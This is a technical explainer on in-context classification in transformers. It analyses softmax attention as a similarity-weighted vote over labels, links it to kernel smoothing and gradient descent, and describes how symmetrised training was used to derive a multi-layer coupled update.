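# How Transformers Classify from Examples in the Prompt: Attention as Label-Aware Averaging

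## What it means for a transformer to classify from examples

In-context classification means predicting a new input's class from labelled examples in the prompt, without changing the network's weights. The network here is a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer holds one vector for each token of its input, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or, in simplified settings, a whole data point. It updates these vectors through a stack of layers, and one run of the prompt through the stack is called a forward pass. Machine learning usually uses labelled examples to change a network's weights, but examples in the prompt change only the vectors, so any learning from them has to happen during the forward pass.

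*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a small example. The prompt starts with about a dozen lines, each containing a sentence, an arrow and a label. "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is labeled "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" is labeled "foo". The last line, "I would not go back to that place", has no label, and the language model completes it with "bar". If the labels were "positive" and "negative", a model could rely partly on what those words mean, but the link between "foo" and pleasant sentences exists only in this prompt. The labeled inputs are the context examples, and the unlabeled input at the end is the query.

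### From sentences to vectors

Real prompts are awkward to analyse because an example's text takes up many tokens and its label sits in a separate token. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual layout, in which each example consists of its text, a connecting token such as the colon in "Label:", and then the label. The prompt ends with the query and its connecting token, and the model's prediction of the next token is its answer.

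Theoretical work replaces all this with a short list of vectors. The prompt holds $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, the features of the example. Each $y_i$ is a one-hot label, a vector of length $K$ (the number of classes) with a 1 in the position of the example's class and 0 elsewhere; with three classes, a member of the second has the label $(0,1,0)$. Features and label together make up one token, and the query has zeros where its label would go:

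$$z_i = (x_i, y_i) \quad (i = 1,\dots,n), \qquad z_q = (x_q, 0).$$

After the last layer, the label part of the query's vector holds $K$ class scores, and the largest is the prediction.

The stylised prompt gives the network each input already joined to its label. This is a fairly mild simplification, since *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single attention layer can do the joining if the tokens also carry their positions. Providing ready-made features is a larger simplification, because a language model must first derive features from the words, such as whether a sentence is a complaint.

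The labels need a rule that changes from prompt to prompt, or the network could simply store it in its weights. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, draw $K$ hidden directions $w_1,\dots,w_K$ of length one for every prompt and assign each input to the direction with which it aligns best:

$$\text{class of } x_i \;=\; \arg\max_{c}\; w_c^\top x_i .$$

Their standard setting has three classes, seven features and 64 context examples. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, so some lie very close to the boundary between two classes. The network never receives the directions and has to infer the boundary from the examples. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) uses nearly the same rule, with all inputs on the unit sphere. It also puts the same number of examples from each class in every prompt, because otherwise a network could score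 well by predicting the most common label.

### One attention layer

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For the stylised prompt, one layer of it updates every token $j$, whether a context example or the query, as follows:

$$z_j \;\leftarrow\; z_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ji}\, W_P W_V z_i, \qquad a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(s_{ji})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp(s_{jm})}, \qquad s_{ji} = \frac{(W_Q z_j)^\top (W_K z_i)}{\sqrt{d+K}} .$$

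Each layer has its own weights, the four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_P$. The layer computes a query vector $W_Q z_j$ for token $j$ and a key vector $W_K z_i$ for every context example. The score $s_{ji}$ is their inner product, scaled by the size of the token. (In this field, "query" on its own means the input to classify, but every token has a query vector, whether it is an example or the query.) The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ji}$, which are positive and sum to one over the context examples. The layer then averages the value vectors $W_V z_i$ with these weights, multiplies the result by $W_P$, and adds it to the old vector $z_j$.

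That last addition is the residual connection. It lets a token keep what it already held, so each layer adds a correction to the same vector. The first $d$ entries of this vector are the token's features and the last $K$ are its label state. The label state starts as the one-hot label for a context example and as zeros for the query. After one layer it can be any set of class scores.

The sums run over the $n$ context examples and exclude the query because of a mask. Lutz and colleagues implement the mask by adding $-\infty$ to every score that has the query as a source, which makes the query's weight exactly zero after the softmax. The context examples can all attend to one another but not to the query, so their updates don't depend on which query follows them. A language model has a stricter mask that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first example in its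 prompt gets nothing from the second.

Much of the theory concerns linear attention, which omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights, $a_{ji} = s_{ji}$. These weights can be negative and need not sum to one. This makes the algebra far easier, but rescaling the scores no longer changes the relative weights of the labels, as *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) points out. In softmax attention, training can multiply all scores by ten to concentrate the weights on the few best-matching examples, or shrink the scores towards zero to even out the weights into a plain average.

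Full-sized transformers also run several attention units, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Between attention steps, they apply a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to each token separately, and they rescale the vectors to a standard size. Lutz and colleagues leave out all three so that they can work out the computation from the weights. They keep the softmax, which most earlier attempts to extract a complete algorithm had dropped.

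### Three procedures older than the transformer

Kernel smoothing predicts by averaging the known labels, with more weight on examples similar to the query. Its standard form is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which Nadaraya and Watson published in 1964:

$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(x_q, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(x_q, x_i)} , \qquad \text{for instance with } \kappa(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

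The kernel $\kappa$ measures similarity, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast similarity falls off with distance. Suppose a prompt has three examples, one labeled "foo" with a kernel value of 0.9 and two labeled "bar" with kernel values of 0.5 and 0.1. The values sum to 1.5, so "foo" gets 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and "bar" gets 0.4. The estimator resembles softmax attention, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as an early precursor of attention. However, *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes that Nadaraya–Watson weights depend only on distances between inputs, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity from the responses it has to predict.

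Mean shift takes the same kind of weighted average but applies it to positions instead of labels. It is a clustering procedure and uses no labels at all. Each step moves a point to the weighted average of the data around it:

$$x \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(x, x_i)\, x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(x, x_i)} .$$

Mean shift goes back to Fukunaga and Hostetler (1975), in *The estimation of the gradient of a density function*, who wanted to find the direction in which data become denser. Comaniciu and Meer (2002), in *Mean Shift*, prove that for a broad class of kernels, repeated mean-shift steps converge to a point where the estimated density is level, in practice usually a local peak. Points that arrive at the same peak form a cluster. Comaniciu and Meer also show that the Nadaraya–Watson formula for kernel smoothing becomes the mean-shift step when the value to predict at each data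 point is the point's own position.

Mean shift can give different results depending on whether the data stay fixed while the points move. In the original procedure, which Cheng (1995), in *Mean Shift, Mode Seeking, and Clustering*, calls blurring, all the data points move at once, so each step averages over a dataset that the previous step has changed. The alternative is to move copies of the points over fixed data. For two data points one unit apart and the kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/\lambda^2)$, copies that move over the fixed pair settle in two separate places if $\lambda$ is below about 0.71. Under blurring, the two points approach their midpoint whatever the value of $\lambda$. Carreira-Perpiñán (2015), in *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*, reports that blurring with a Gaussian kernel eventually draws any dataset together into a single point. Tight, distinct clusters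 form on the way, and the user has to stop the procedure at that stage to keep them. A stack of attention layers is closer to blurring, since the context examples change from layer to layer along with the query. However, the residual connection adds the average to the old position, while mean shift replaces the old position with the average. The number of layers is also fixed before the prompt arrives, so nobody has to decide when to stop.

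Gradient descent fits a model to the examples and then applies the model to the query. Let a $K \times d$ matrix $W$ give the class scores $Wx$, and let the loss be the mean squared error $L(W) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \|W x_i - y_i\|^2$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix to

$$W \;\leftarrow\; W + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

The term in brackets is the error on example $i$, the gap between its true label and its current prediction. If $W$ starts at zero, the error is just the label, and the prediction for the query after one step is

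$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i^\top x_q)\, y_i .$$

This is a sum of labels weighted by raw inner products, which linear attention can compute in one layer. Dragutinović and colleagues derive the same class scores for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification. With all weights at zero, every class has predicted probability $1/K$. This constant shifts all the class scores equally, so it doesn't affect the prediction. The first step of gradient descent is therefore also a kind of label averaging. From the second step on, the errors differ from the labels, so the updates no longer resemble label averaging.

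### Four candidate answers

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, asks of such procedures, "which of these algorithms does a trained transformer emulate?" The literature offers four main answers for classification. The first is that the transformer takes a single weighted vote over the labels, as in kernel smoothing. The second, from Lutz and colleagues, is that it averages repeatedly, with each layer using one set of weights to update both features and label states (the coupled update). The third, from von Oswald and colleagues, is that it runs gradient descent, with one step per layer. The fourth, from work on language models that includes Gao and Gao's, is that certain attention heads find the context examples that match the query and copy their labels.

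A proof that a transformer *can* carry out one of these procedures does not show which one it uses. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) proves that a transformer can implement the Nadaraya–Watson estimator exactly. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, construct a softmax transformer in which every layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent, normalised in size. Both results hold for the same broad family of networks. Zhang and Cao also obtain their layer by training, but they train it to match a gradient step. This shows that attention can learn the step, but not whether a network trained only on right answers would learn it.

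Comparing accuracies does not settle the matter either, because accuracy depends only on which class score is largest, and different procedures can agree on that for every prompt. In the example with "foo" and "bar", replacing the inner product in the one-step gradient formula with the kernel $\kappa$ gives scores of $0.9\,\eta/3$ for "foo" and $0.6\,\eta/3$ for "bar", while kernel smoothing gives 0.6 and 0.4. For any prompt, the two methods' scores differ only by a positive factor common to both classes, so with the same kernel the methods always choose the same class and have equal accuracy. Their confidence differs, however. In the experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues, one step of kernel gradient descent essentially matched the accuracy of a trained softmax layer but had a clearly higher loss, because its step size could not adapt to the prompt.

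Methods with less in common can also produce similar curves. The transformers of Lutz and colleagues perform about as well as logistic regression and a linear support vector machine across a range of prompt lengths, though neither of those methods classifies by averaging labels. Even two networks that give identical outputs on all prompts may compute them in different steps. Lutz and colleagues give the example of a network that performs gradient descent but stores intermediate results in coordinates that rotate from layer to layer. Its predictions would match those of ordinary gradient descent even though its activations would look disordered.

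Lutz and colleagues use much stricter comparisons than accuracy. They compare the probability that two models give to the correct class, the direction in which a small change to the query would move the class scores, and the influence of each context example on those scores. These comparisons still concern behaviour, so an argument about mechanism also needs the weights or experiments that alter activations inside the network. Prompts on which the candidate algorithms disagree also help distinguish them. For instance, adding an unlabelled example can change the winning class under repeated averaging, because it shifts the features of the other tokens before the later layers compute their weights. It cannot change the winner of a kernel-smoothing vote, because it adds nothing to the numerator and scales all the class scores down by the same factor.

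## One attention layer as a similarity-weighted vote over labels

In a network with only one attention layer, kernel smoothing and gradient descent are compatible explanations, because the layer's formula fits both. Dragutinović and colleagues show this by taking one step of gradient descent on a linear classifier, replacing the inner product with a Gaussian kernel, and then normalising the weights, which gives softmax attention.

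### From a gradient step to softmax attention

Cross-entropy leads to the same sum of labels, weighted by inner products, as one gradient step on squared error. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With class scores $Wx$ and predicted probabilities $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, its gradient on an example $(x, y)$ is

$$\nabla_W L = (p - y)\,x^\top .$$

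Every entry of $p$ is $1/K$ at $W = 0$, so the matrix $W_1$ after one step gives the query the scores

$$W_1 x_q = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i^\top x_q)\,y_i \;-\; \left[\frac{\eta}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^\top x_q\right]\mathbf{1} .$$

The last term, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, is the constant shift that leaves the prediction unchanged. Linear attention computes the remaining sum if $W_Q^\top W_K$ compares only the features of two tokens and $W_P W_V$ copies only the label, scaled by $\eta/n$.

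The next stage replaces each input $x$ with a transformed version $\varphi(x)$. The derivation is otherwise the same, with the kernel $\kappa(x_i, x_q) = \varphi(x_i)^\top \varphi(x_q)$ in place of the inner product. The Gaussian kernel also has this form, although its $\varphi(x)$ has infinitely many entries. Dragutinović and colleagues handle that case by taking the gradient step on functions instead of on a matrix.

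The last stage assumes that all inputs have length one. Then $\|x_i - x_q\|^2 = 2 - 2x_i^\top x_q$, and the Gaussian kernel becomes

$$\kappa(x_i, x_q) = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{\beta x_i^\top x_q}, \qquad \beta = 1/\sigma^2 .$$

The exponential of a scaled inner product is also the numerator of a softmax attention weight. To get the denominator, Dragutinović and colleagues let the learning rate depend on the prompt, $\eta(X) = c_\eta\, n / \sum_i \kappa(x_i, x_q)$, with a constant $c_\eta$. The class scores are then

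$$\hat{y}_q = c_\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta x_i^\top x_q}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_m^\top x_q}}\; y_i .$$

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimate multiplied by $c_\eta$. The scale $\beta$ sets how sharply the vote favours near examples, and $c_\eta$ sets how confident the network is for a given share of the vote. Without the assumption about length, softmax attention would give long vectors extra weight regardless of their distance from the query. Dragutinović and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because most transformers rescale their vectors to a standard length.

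The step and the vote coincide because the order of multiplication makes no difference:

$$\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)x_q = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

Gradient descent combines the examples into a matrix and then applies it to the query, while attention compares each example with the query and then adds up the weighted labels. In a linear attention layer, both orders give the same result, so any experiment that supports "one step of gradient descent" supports "a weighted vote" equally well. For softmax attention, the vote is arguably the more natural description. Ordinary gradient descent fixes its step size before the query arrives, but here the step size depends on how many examples lie near the query, because softmax divides by the sum of the similarity weights. Kernel smoothing already includes this division.

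### A vote among four examples

A small case shows what the softmax changes. The prompt has one example of class A, at $(1, 0)$, and three of class B, at $(0.8, 0.6)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. The query is also at $(1, 0)$.

| Example | Class | Inner product with query | Softmax weight, $\beta = 1$ | Softmax weight, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | A | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$ | B | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
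| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | B | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| $(0, 1)$ | B | 0.0 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Linear attention adds up the query's inner products with the examples in each class. A gets 1.0 and B gets 1.4, so B wins even though the query is identical to an A example. Multiplying the inner products by ten gives 10 against 14 and the same wrong answer. This happens because linear attention uses only the sum of each class's inputs, here $(1, 0)$ for A and $(1.4, 2.4)$ for B, and the sum doesn't preserve the positions of the individual examples.

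Softmax attention at a scale of 1 also picks B, by 0.65 to 0.35. But A overtakes B at a scale of about 2.7 and has 0.87 of the vote at a scale of 10, so softmax helps only if training finds a suitable scale.

### What trained layers do

Dragutinović and colleagues trained one-layer networks on their task of classifying points on a sphere, with five classes, 100 context examples and five dimensions. They trained all the weight matrices from small random values, so nothing forced the layer into the form of a vote. For comparison, they searched for the two constants in the formula above that gave the lowest loss on the task, without fitting them to the network.

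On 512 new prompts, the trained softmax layer and the formula gave almost the same loss, the same probability for the correct class and the same spread of probability over the classes. They also responded similarly to small changes in the query. The linear layer matched one ordinary gradient step just as closely. The softmax layer matched the formula less closely in ten dimensions, probably because training had not finished. The value of $c_\eta$ was still growing, and the search found its best value near 8,000.

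The trained weights support the same conclusion. In three dimensions, $W_Q^\top W_K$ came to resemble a multiple of the identity on the features and zero elsewhere, and the product of the value and output matrices mostly copied labels. Dragutinović and colleagues read the two constants off these matrices and put them into the formula, which reproduced the network's predictions. Somewhat different constants gave a visibly worse match. The measured values correspond to a scale of about 11 and a $c_\eta$ of about 7, so the right-hand column of the table is close to what this layer learned. With a $c_\eta$ of 7, a two-class vote of 0.87 to 0.13 becomes a probability of more than 0.99 for the leading class.

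The learned scale depends on the dimension. In two dimensions, the layer attends only to examples very close to the query. In higher dimensions, few examples are that close and many are nearly at right angles to the query, so the layer also attends to more distant examples and compensates with a larger $c_\eta$.

Softmax attention has two advantages over linear attention here. Training can tune its width, and its step size adapts to the prompt. To separate their effects, Dragutinović and colleagues compared four models on the two-dimensional task, using prompts of different lengths.

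| Model | Tuned width | Adaptive step size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | no | no | clearly worse than full softmax attention |
| Softmax attention with $\sigma^2 = 1$ | no | yes | little benefit from the adaptive step |
| One step of kernel gradient descent | yes | no | nearly the accuracy of full softmax attention, higher loss |
| Full softmax attention | yes | yes | high accuracy and the lowest loss |

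Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the width. The second model's fixed width is equivalent to a scale of 1. At that scale, softmax attention makes the same mistake as linear attention in the four-example prompt.

The adaptive step size mainly improves the model's confidence. Suppose ten examples lie very close to one query and split six to four between two classes, while another query has a single close neighbour. Without normalisation, the winning margin is 2 for the contested query and 1 for the clear one, so the model is more confident about the contested query when it should be less confident. After normalisation, the margins are 0.2 and 1. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on about 4,000 prompts with examples bunched to one side, placing the query in either the most crowded spot or the emptiest. No single fixed step size was best for both positions.

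Some training runs ended with a different solution, which Dragutinović and colleagues call elimination. In selection, the layer attends to the examples most like the query and adds their labels, while in elimination it attends to the examples least like the query and subtracts their labels. Both constants in the formula are then negative. With a scale of $-10$, the B example at $(0, 1)$ gets more than 99% of the weight in the four-example prompt, and subtracting its label makes the layer predict A.

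Over 20 random starts per setting, training usually led to selection, and elimination appeared mostly when there were few classes. That makes sense, since ruling out one class settles the answer only when there are two. Both solutions probably arise because of how training starts. When the weights are tiny, softmax attention is almost linear, and for balanced classes the differences between the scores depend only on the product of $\beta$ and $c_\eta$. Two negative constants then work as well as two positive ones.

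The vote also depends on varied training tasks. Dragutinović and colleagues added an MLP, which gave the network the capacity to memorise, and reused a fixed number of labelling rules throughout training. With two rules, the network seems to have memorised them immediately. With 16, it first learned to use the examples, and at that stage its attention weights resembled the constructed ones. It then gradually switched to memorised rules, and its accuracy on new rules fell. With 512 or more, it kept learning from the examples for much longer.

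### What theorems say about training one layer

These experiments cover one family of tasks and a few dozen runs. Several theorems give more general results about gradient descent but assume more about the network. They usually fix the value weights so that the layer copies labels, and training determines only the similarity measure. They show that training can produce a good vote, but the evidence that training leads to voting in the first place comes from the experiments, which restrict the network less.

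Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, study linear attention on classes that form Gaussian clouds with different centres and a common covariance matrix $\Lambda$. With two classes labelled $\pm 1$, their layer gives class $+1$ the probability

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}, \qquad r = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} M\, x_q ,$$

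where $M$ is the matrix that training has to find. They prove that gradient descent shrinks the distance to the best $M$ by at least a constant factor at every step. For long training prompts, the best $M$ is close to $2\Lambda^{-1}$. The layer then approximates linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that compares the query with the difference between the class means after correcting for the shape of the clouds. With enough examples, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and the result extends to more than two classes.

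The trained layer beat linear discriminant analysis on short prompts in their experiments. Its weights already contain the covariance, which linear discriminant analysis has to estimate from the prompt. The layer therefore needs the covariance to be the same in training and testing. It also needs balanced classes, with centres of equal size by a measure that takes the covariance into account. If class $+1$ makes up a fraction $p_1$ of the examples and class $-1$ a fraction $p_0$, the average in the formula tends to $p_1\mu_1 - p_0\mu_0$ instead of half the difference between the centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. A longer prompt doesn't correct this. The three-to-one imbalance in the four-example prompt works against class A in much the same way.

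Shen and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of training tasks. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, ask how many tasks a similar layer needs. Their two classes have centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, which are far apart during training. If the test prompt is informative enough, the number of training tasks may only need to grow roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. In simple cases, each training prompt needs only one labelled example. The trained layer can also tolerate wrong labels in the test prompt, although the training prompts had none.

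When some context labels are wrong, the layer shows what Frei and Vardi call benign overfitting in context. It returns the wrong label if the query repeats a mislabelled example, yet it classifies new queries almost as well as possible. In high dimensions, a typical example's inner product with itself is far larger than its inner products with the others, so a repeated example outvotes all the others combined. A new query has no such match, and the wrong labels mostly cancel out in the average. In the four-example prompt, which has only two dimensions, the other examples outvoted the exact match.

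*In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of a linear-attention layer into parts. The labels are random, with probabilities that depend on a hidden direction. In the limit of high dimension, the layer's score for the query is the true score times a constant, plus noise from the finite test prompt and the finite number of training tasks. Longer test prompts always reduce the error because the layer averages over more examples. More training tasks reduce the noise but can leave the layer over- or underconfident. The derivation is partly heuristic, but its predictions closely matched simulations, including ones that trained all the query, key and value weights. A softmax layer behaved similarly in some respects, but the formula does not describe it.

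It is unclear how much of this carries over to softmax attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that softmax attention approaches a linear counterpart as prompts get longer, and uses this to transfer results about training. But the two kinds of attention behaved quite differently at the prompt lengths Dragutinović and colleagues used.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, analyse softmax attention directly. Their inputs are random points on a sphere with random labels, and the correct answer is the label of the example nearest to the query. They prove that gradient descent, from a particular starting point, reduces the squared error to zero. The relevant weights can be described by two numbers. One is the scale $\beta$, which grows without limit, and the other keeps the query from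 attending to its own empty label slot. In the four-example prompt, increasing $\beta$ would push A's share from 0.87 towards 1.

In experiments with random starting weights, the layer also approached the nearest-neighbour rule. But Li and colleagues made that rule the target, so their result shows only that a layer can learn it, not that training on other tasks would lead to it. When labels are random, the second-nearest example gives no information about the answer, and any weight on it makes the prediction worse. In the task of Dragutinović and colleagues, nearby examples tend to share a class, so averaging over several of them improves the prediction.

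In *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context*, Le, Lok and colleagues (2026) find similar sharpening in a layer that averages positions instead of labels. Each example is a number between 0 and 1, labelled positive if it lies below a hidden threshold that the layer has to estimate. The attention weights are proportional to $e^{\lambda y_i + \mu x_i}$, so they depend on labels as well as features and favour large numbers with positive labels. Training first balances $\lambda$ against $\mu$ and then increases both, ever more slowly, until nearly all the weight is on the largest positive example.

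### How good can a single vote be?

Any local average faces a trade-off. A narrow window contains few examples, so the average is noisy, while a wide one includes examples that say little about the query. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, work out the best possible compromise for predicting numbers instead of classes. In their simplest case, the inputs lie on a single surface of dimension $d'$ inside a larger space. A window of width $h$ contains on the order of $n h^{d'}$ examples. If the function to predict has smoothness $\alpha$, the squared error from the window's width is on the order of $h^{2\alpha}$ and the error from noise on the order of $1/(n h^{d'})$. Setting the two equal gives

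$$h \sim n^{-1/(2\alpha + d')}, \qquad \text{error} \sim n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + d')} .$$

Seo and Kim prove that no method can achieve a better worst-case rate. For $\alpha = 1$, halving the error takes about four times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. The best window also widens with dimension, as it did in the trained layers of Dragutinović and colleagues.

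The transformer that Seo and Kim build to reach this rate has many layers because it first estimates the direction of the surface around the query and then fits a polynomial to the nearby examples. For $\alpha$ up to 1, the polynomial is a constant, so the fit is a weighted average, like the vote. Their theory does not directly cover classes with sharp boundaries, but it suggests that a single well-tuned vote can be hard to improve on when the examples are noisy and the only useful information is that nearby inputs have similar answers.

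A single softmax layer still cannot implement some simple rules. One is a majority vote among the k nearest examples, where k is odd and at least three, and the vote leaves out at least two examples. Wu and Cao (2026) prove in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* that, for any fixed weights, the layer gets some prompts wrong even when the distances to the query are clearly different.

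Suppose the examples, from nearest to farthest, have the labels A, B, B, A, A, and their inner products with the query fall in equal steps. The majority label among the nearest three is B, but softmax attention always gives A more total weight. The weights are proportional to $1, r, r^2, r^3, r^4$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1, and $1 + r^3 + r^4$ always exceeds $r + r^2$. When $r$ is small, the nearest example alone outweighs both Bs, and when $r$ is close to 1, the two farthest examples add enough weight for A to win. Wu and Cao show that the same layer can compute the majority if it runs repeatedly, picking one neighbour at a time and masking it before the next pass.

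A single attention layer also weights the examples by their original features. It updates every token, but a one-layer network reads its answer from the query immediately afterwards, so the updates to the context examples go unused. The ratio between two examples' weights, $e^{\beta (x_i - x_m)^\top x_q}$, depends only on those two examples and the query. An example in the middle of a tight group from its own class therefore gets the same weight as one on the edge of another class, if both are equally similar to the query. The network needs at least two layers for the examples to move towards their own class before they influence the query.

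## How the coupled feature-and-label update was derived from trained transformers

To find out what a transformer does with several layers, Lutz and colleagues trained two versions of the same small network, one normally and one with its coordinates shuffled at random inside every layer. The second version's weights became so regular that a few numbers can replace them. Substituting these numbers into the attention formula gives the coupled update, in which features and label states change together from layer to layer.

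### The networks and their training

Lutz and colleagues trained networks with one, two and five layers of single-head softmax attention on their standard task, which has three classes, seven features and 64 context examples. Every prompt has new inputs and class directions, drawn uniformly from all possible directions. The classes have no margin (gap) between them.

Training used 8,192 new prompts at each of 20,000 steps, about 164 million in all, so memorising labelling rules would not have helped. The loss was the cross-entropy on the query's class alone. It set no target for the context examples, so any change to them arises only because it improves the prediction for the query. Accuracy rose with depth, which suggests that the later layers do more than repeat the first layer's vote.

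A token in this task has ten entries, seven for features and three for the label state, so each of a layer's four weight matrices contains 100 numbers. Only two combinations of these matrices affect the output:

$$S = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d+K}}, \qquad U = W_P W_V .$$

The score matrix $S$ determines how strongly two tokens match, through $s_{ji} = z_j^\top S z_i$. The update matrix $U$ determines what a token receives from the examples it attends to. With these two matrices, the attention layer becomes

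$$z_j \;\leftarrow\; z_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ji}\, U z_i, \qquad a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(z_j^\top S z_i)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp(z_j^\top S z_m)} .$$

In a five-layer network, the ten matrices of this kind contain 1,000 numbers. After ordinary training, these numbers show little visible pattern.

### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

Many sets of weights can produce the same function. For instance, multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by the transpose of its inverse leaves $S$ unchanged. Looking at $S$ and $U$ instead of the four original matrices removes this ambiguity, but a network can still spread its intermediate results over the coordinates in many ways, as in the earlier example of gradient descent with rotating coordinates. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, studied the symmetries that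 a network's architecture creates, and their experiments suggest that these carry over into its internal representations.

The random starting weights probably add to the disorder. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves, for a related transformer that learns to predict sequences of tokens, that training in infinitesimally small steps preserves the symmetry between labels if the data and the starting weights both have it. Weights that are all zero have this symmetry, but the networks of Lutz and colleagues could not learn from them, because $W_V$ gets its gradient through $W_P$ and vice versa, so both would stay at zero. Lutz and colleagues instead started with random numbers between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, which treat the coordinates unequally. The task does not penalize these differences as long as the predictions are right.

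Reordering the features of every input by the same permutation doesn't change the correct answer for the query, because the permuted class directions give the same labels: $(Pw)^\top(Px) = w^\top x$ for any permutation matrix $P$. Renaming the classes throughout the prompt renames the answer in the same way. The order of the examples doesn't matter either, but attention without position information is already unaffected by it. Lutz and colleagues wanted the network's internal steps to respect the feature and class symmetries too.

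### Random permutations inside each layer

Their method permutes the coordinates just before attention and reverses the permutation just after it. Let $P$ be a matrix that permutes the seven features among themselves and the three label entries among themselves. The modified layer is

$$z_j \;\leftarrow\; z_j + P^\top \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ji}\, U P z_i, \qquad a_{ji} \propto \exp\!\big((Pz_j)^\top S\,(Pz_i)\big).$$

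Moving the permutations next to the weights gives an ordinary attention layer with $P^\top S P$ in place of $S$ and $P^\top U P$ in place of $U$.

A fixed permutation would therefore achieve nothing. Take a score matrix for just two features,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^\top S P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $P$ swaps the features. If the layer always swapped them, training could learn the second matrix instead of the first, and the layer would compute exactly what it computed before. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, prove this for full transformers and extend it to training. If the starting weights undergo the same permutation, the gradients and the final weights do too. They use the result to hide models and data. A server can train on shuffled features, and the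 trained model is of little use to anyone who doesn't know the permutation.

Lutz and colleagues instead draw a new permutation for every prompt and every layer. There are $7! \times 3! = 30{,}240$ possible draws for each layer, and one set of weights has to work with all of them. In the two-feature example, half the prompts would pass through the first matrix and half through the second. Only a matrix with equal diagonal entries and equal off-diagonal entries gives the same result in both cases. The weights can take other forms, but the output then depends on the draw, which adds noise to the predictions.

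The draws also have to differ between layers. A single permutation shared by all layers would cancel between them, and the network would in effect process a prompt with reordered coordinates. Such prompts are exactly as likely as the originals, so the training objective would not change. With independent draws, a layer can no longer pass a result to the next layer in a fixed feature, such as the fourth, because that feature is in a random position at the next layer.

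Lutz and colleagues use the permutations during training but not during testing, because the trained network gives nearly the same output under every permutation.

The permutations lead to a second network, the symmetrised model, which is trained from scratch. Conclusions about the ordinary network therefore depend on how similarly they behave, and Lutz and colleagues find that the two networks' predictions and sensitivity to the prompt agree closely. The method also favours algorithms that treat all coordinates alike at every layer. If a transformer had to break that symmetry to solve a task, the permutations would either make it perform worse or push it towards a different algorithm. Lutz and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

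### From 100 weights to two

Some of the resulting structure follows from symmetry alone. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) prove in *Deep Sets* that a square weight matrix treats all its coordinates alike only if it has the form $\lambda I + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. In $S$ and $U$, this applies to the feature-feature and label-label blocks. By the same reasoning, each of the two feature-label blocks must contain a single repeated value. Perfect symmetry thus reduces each matrix's 100 entries to six numbers.

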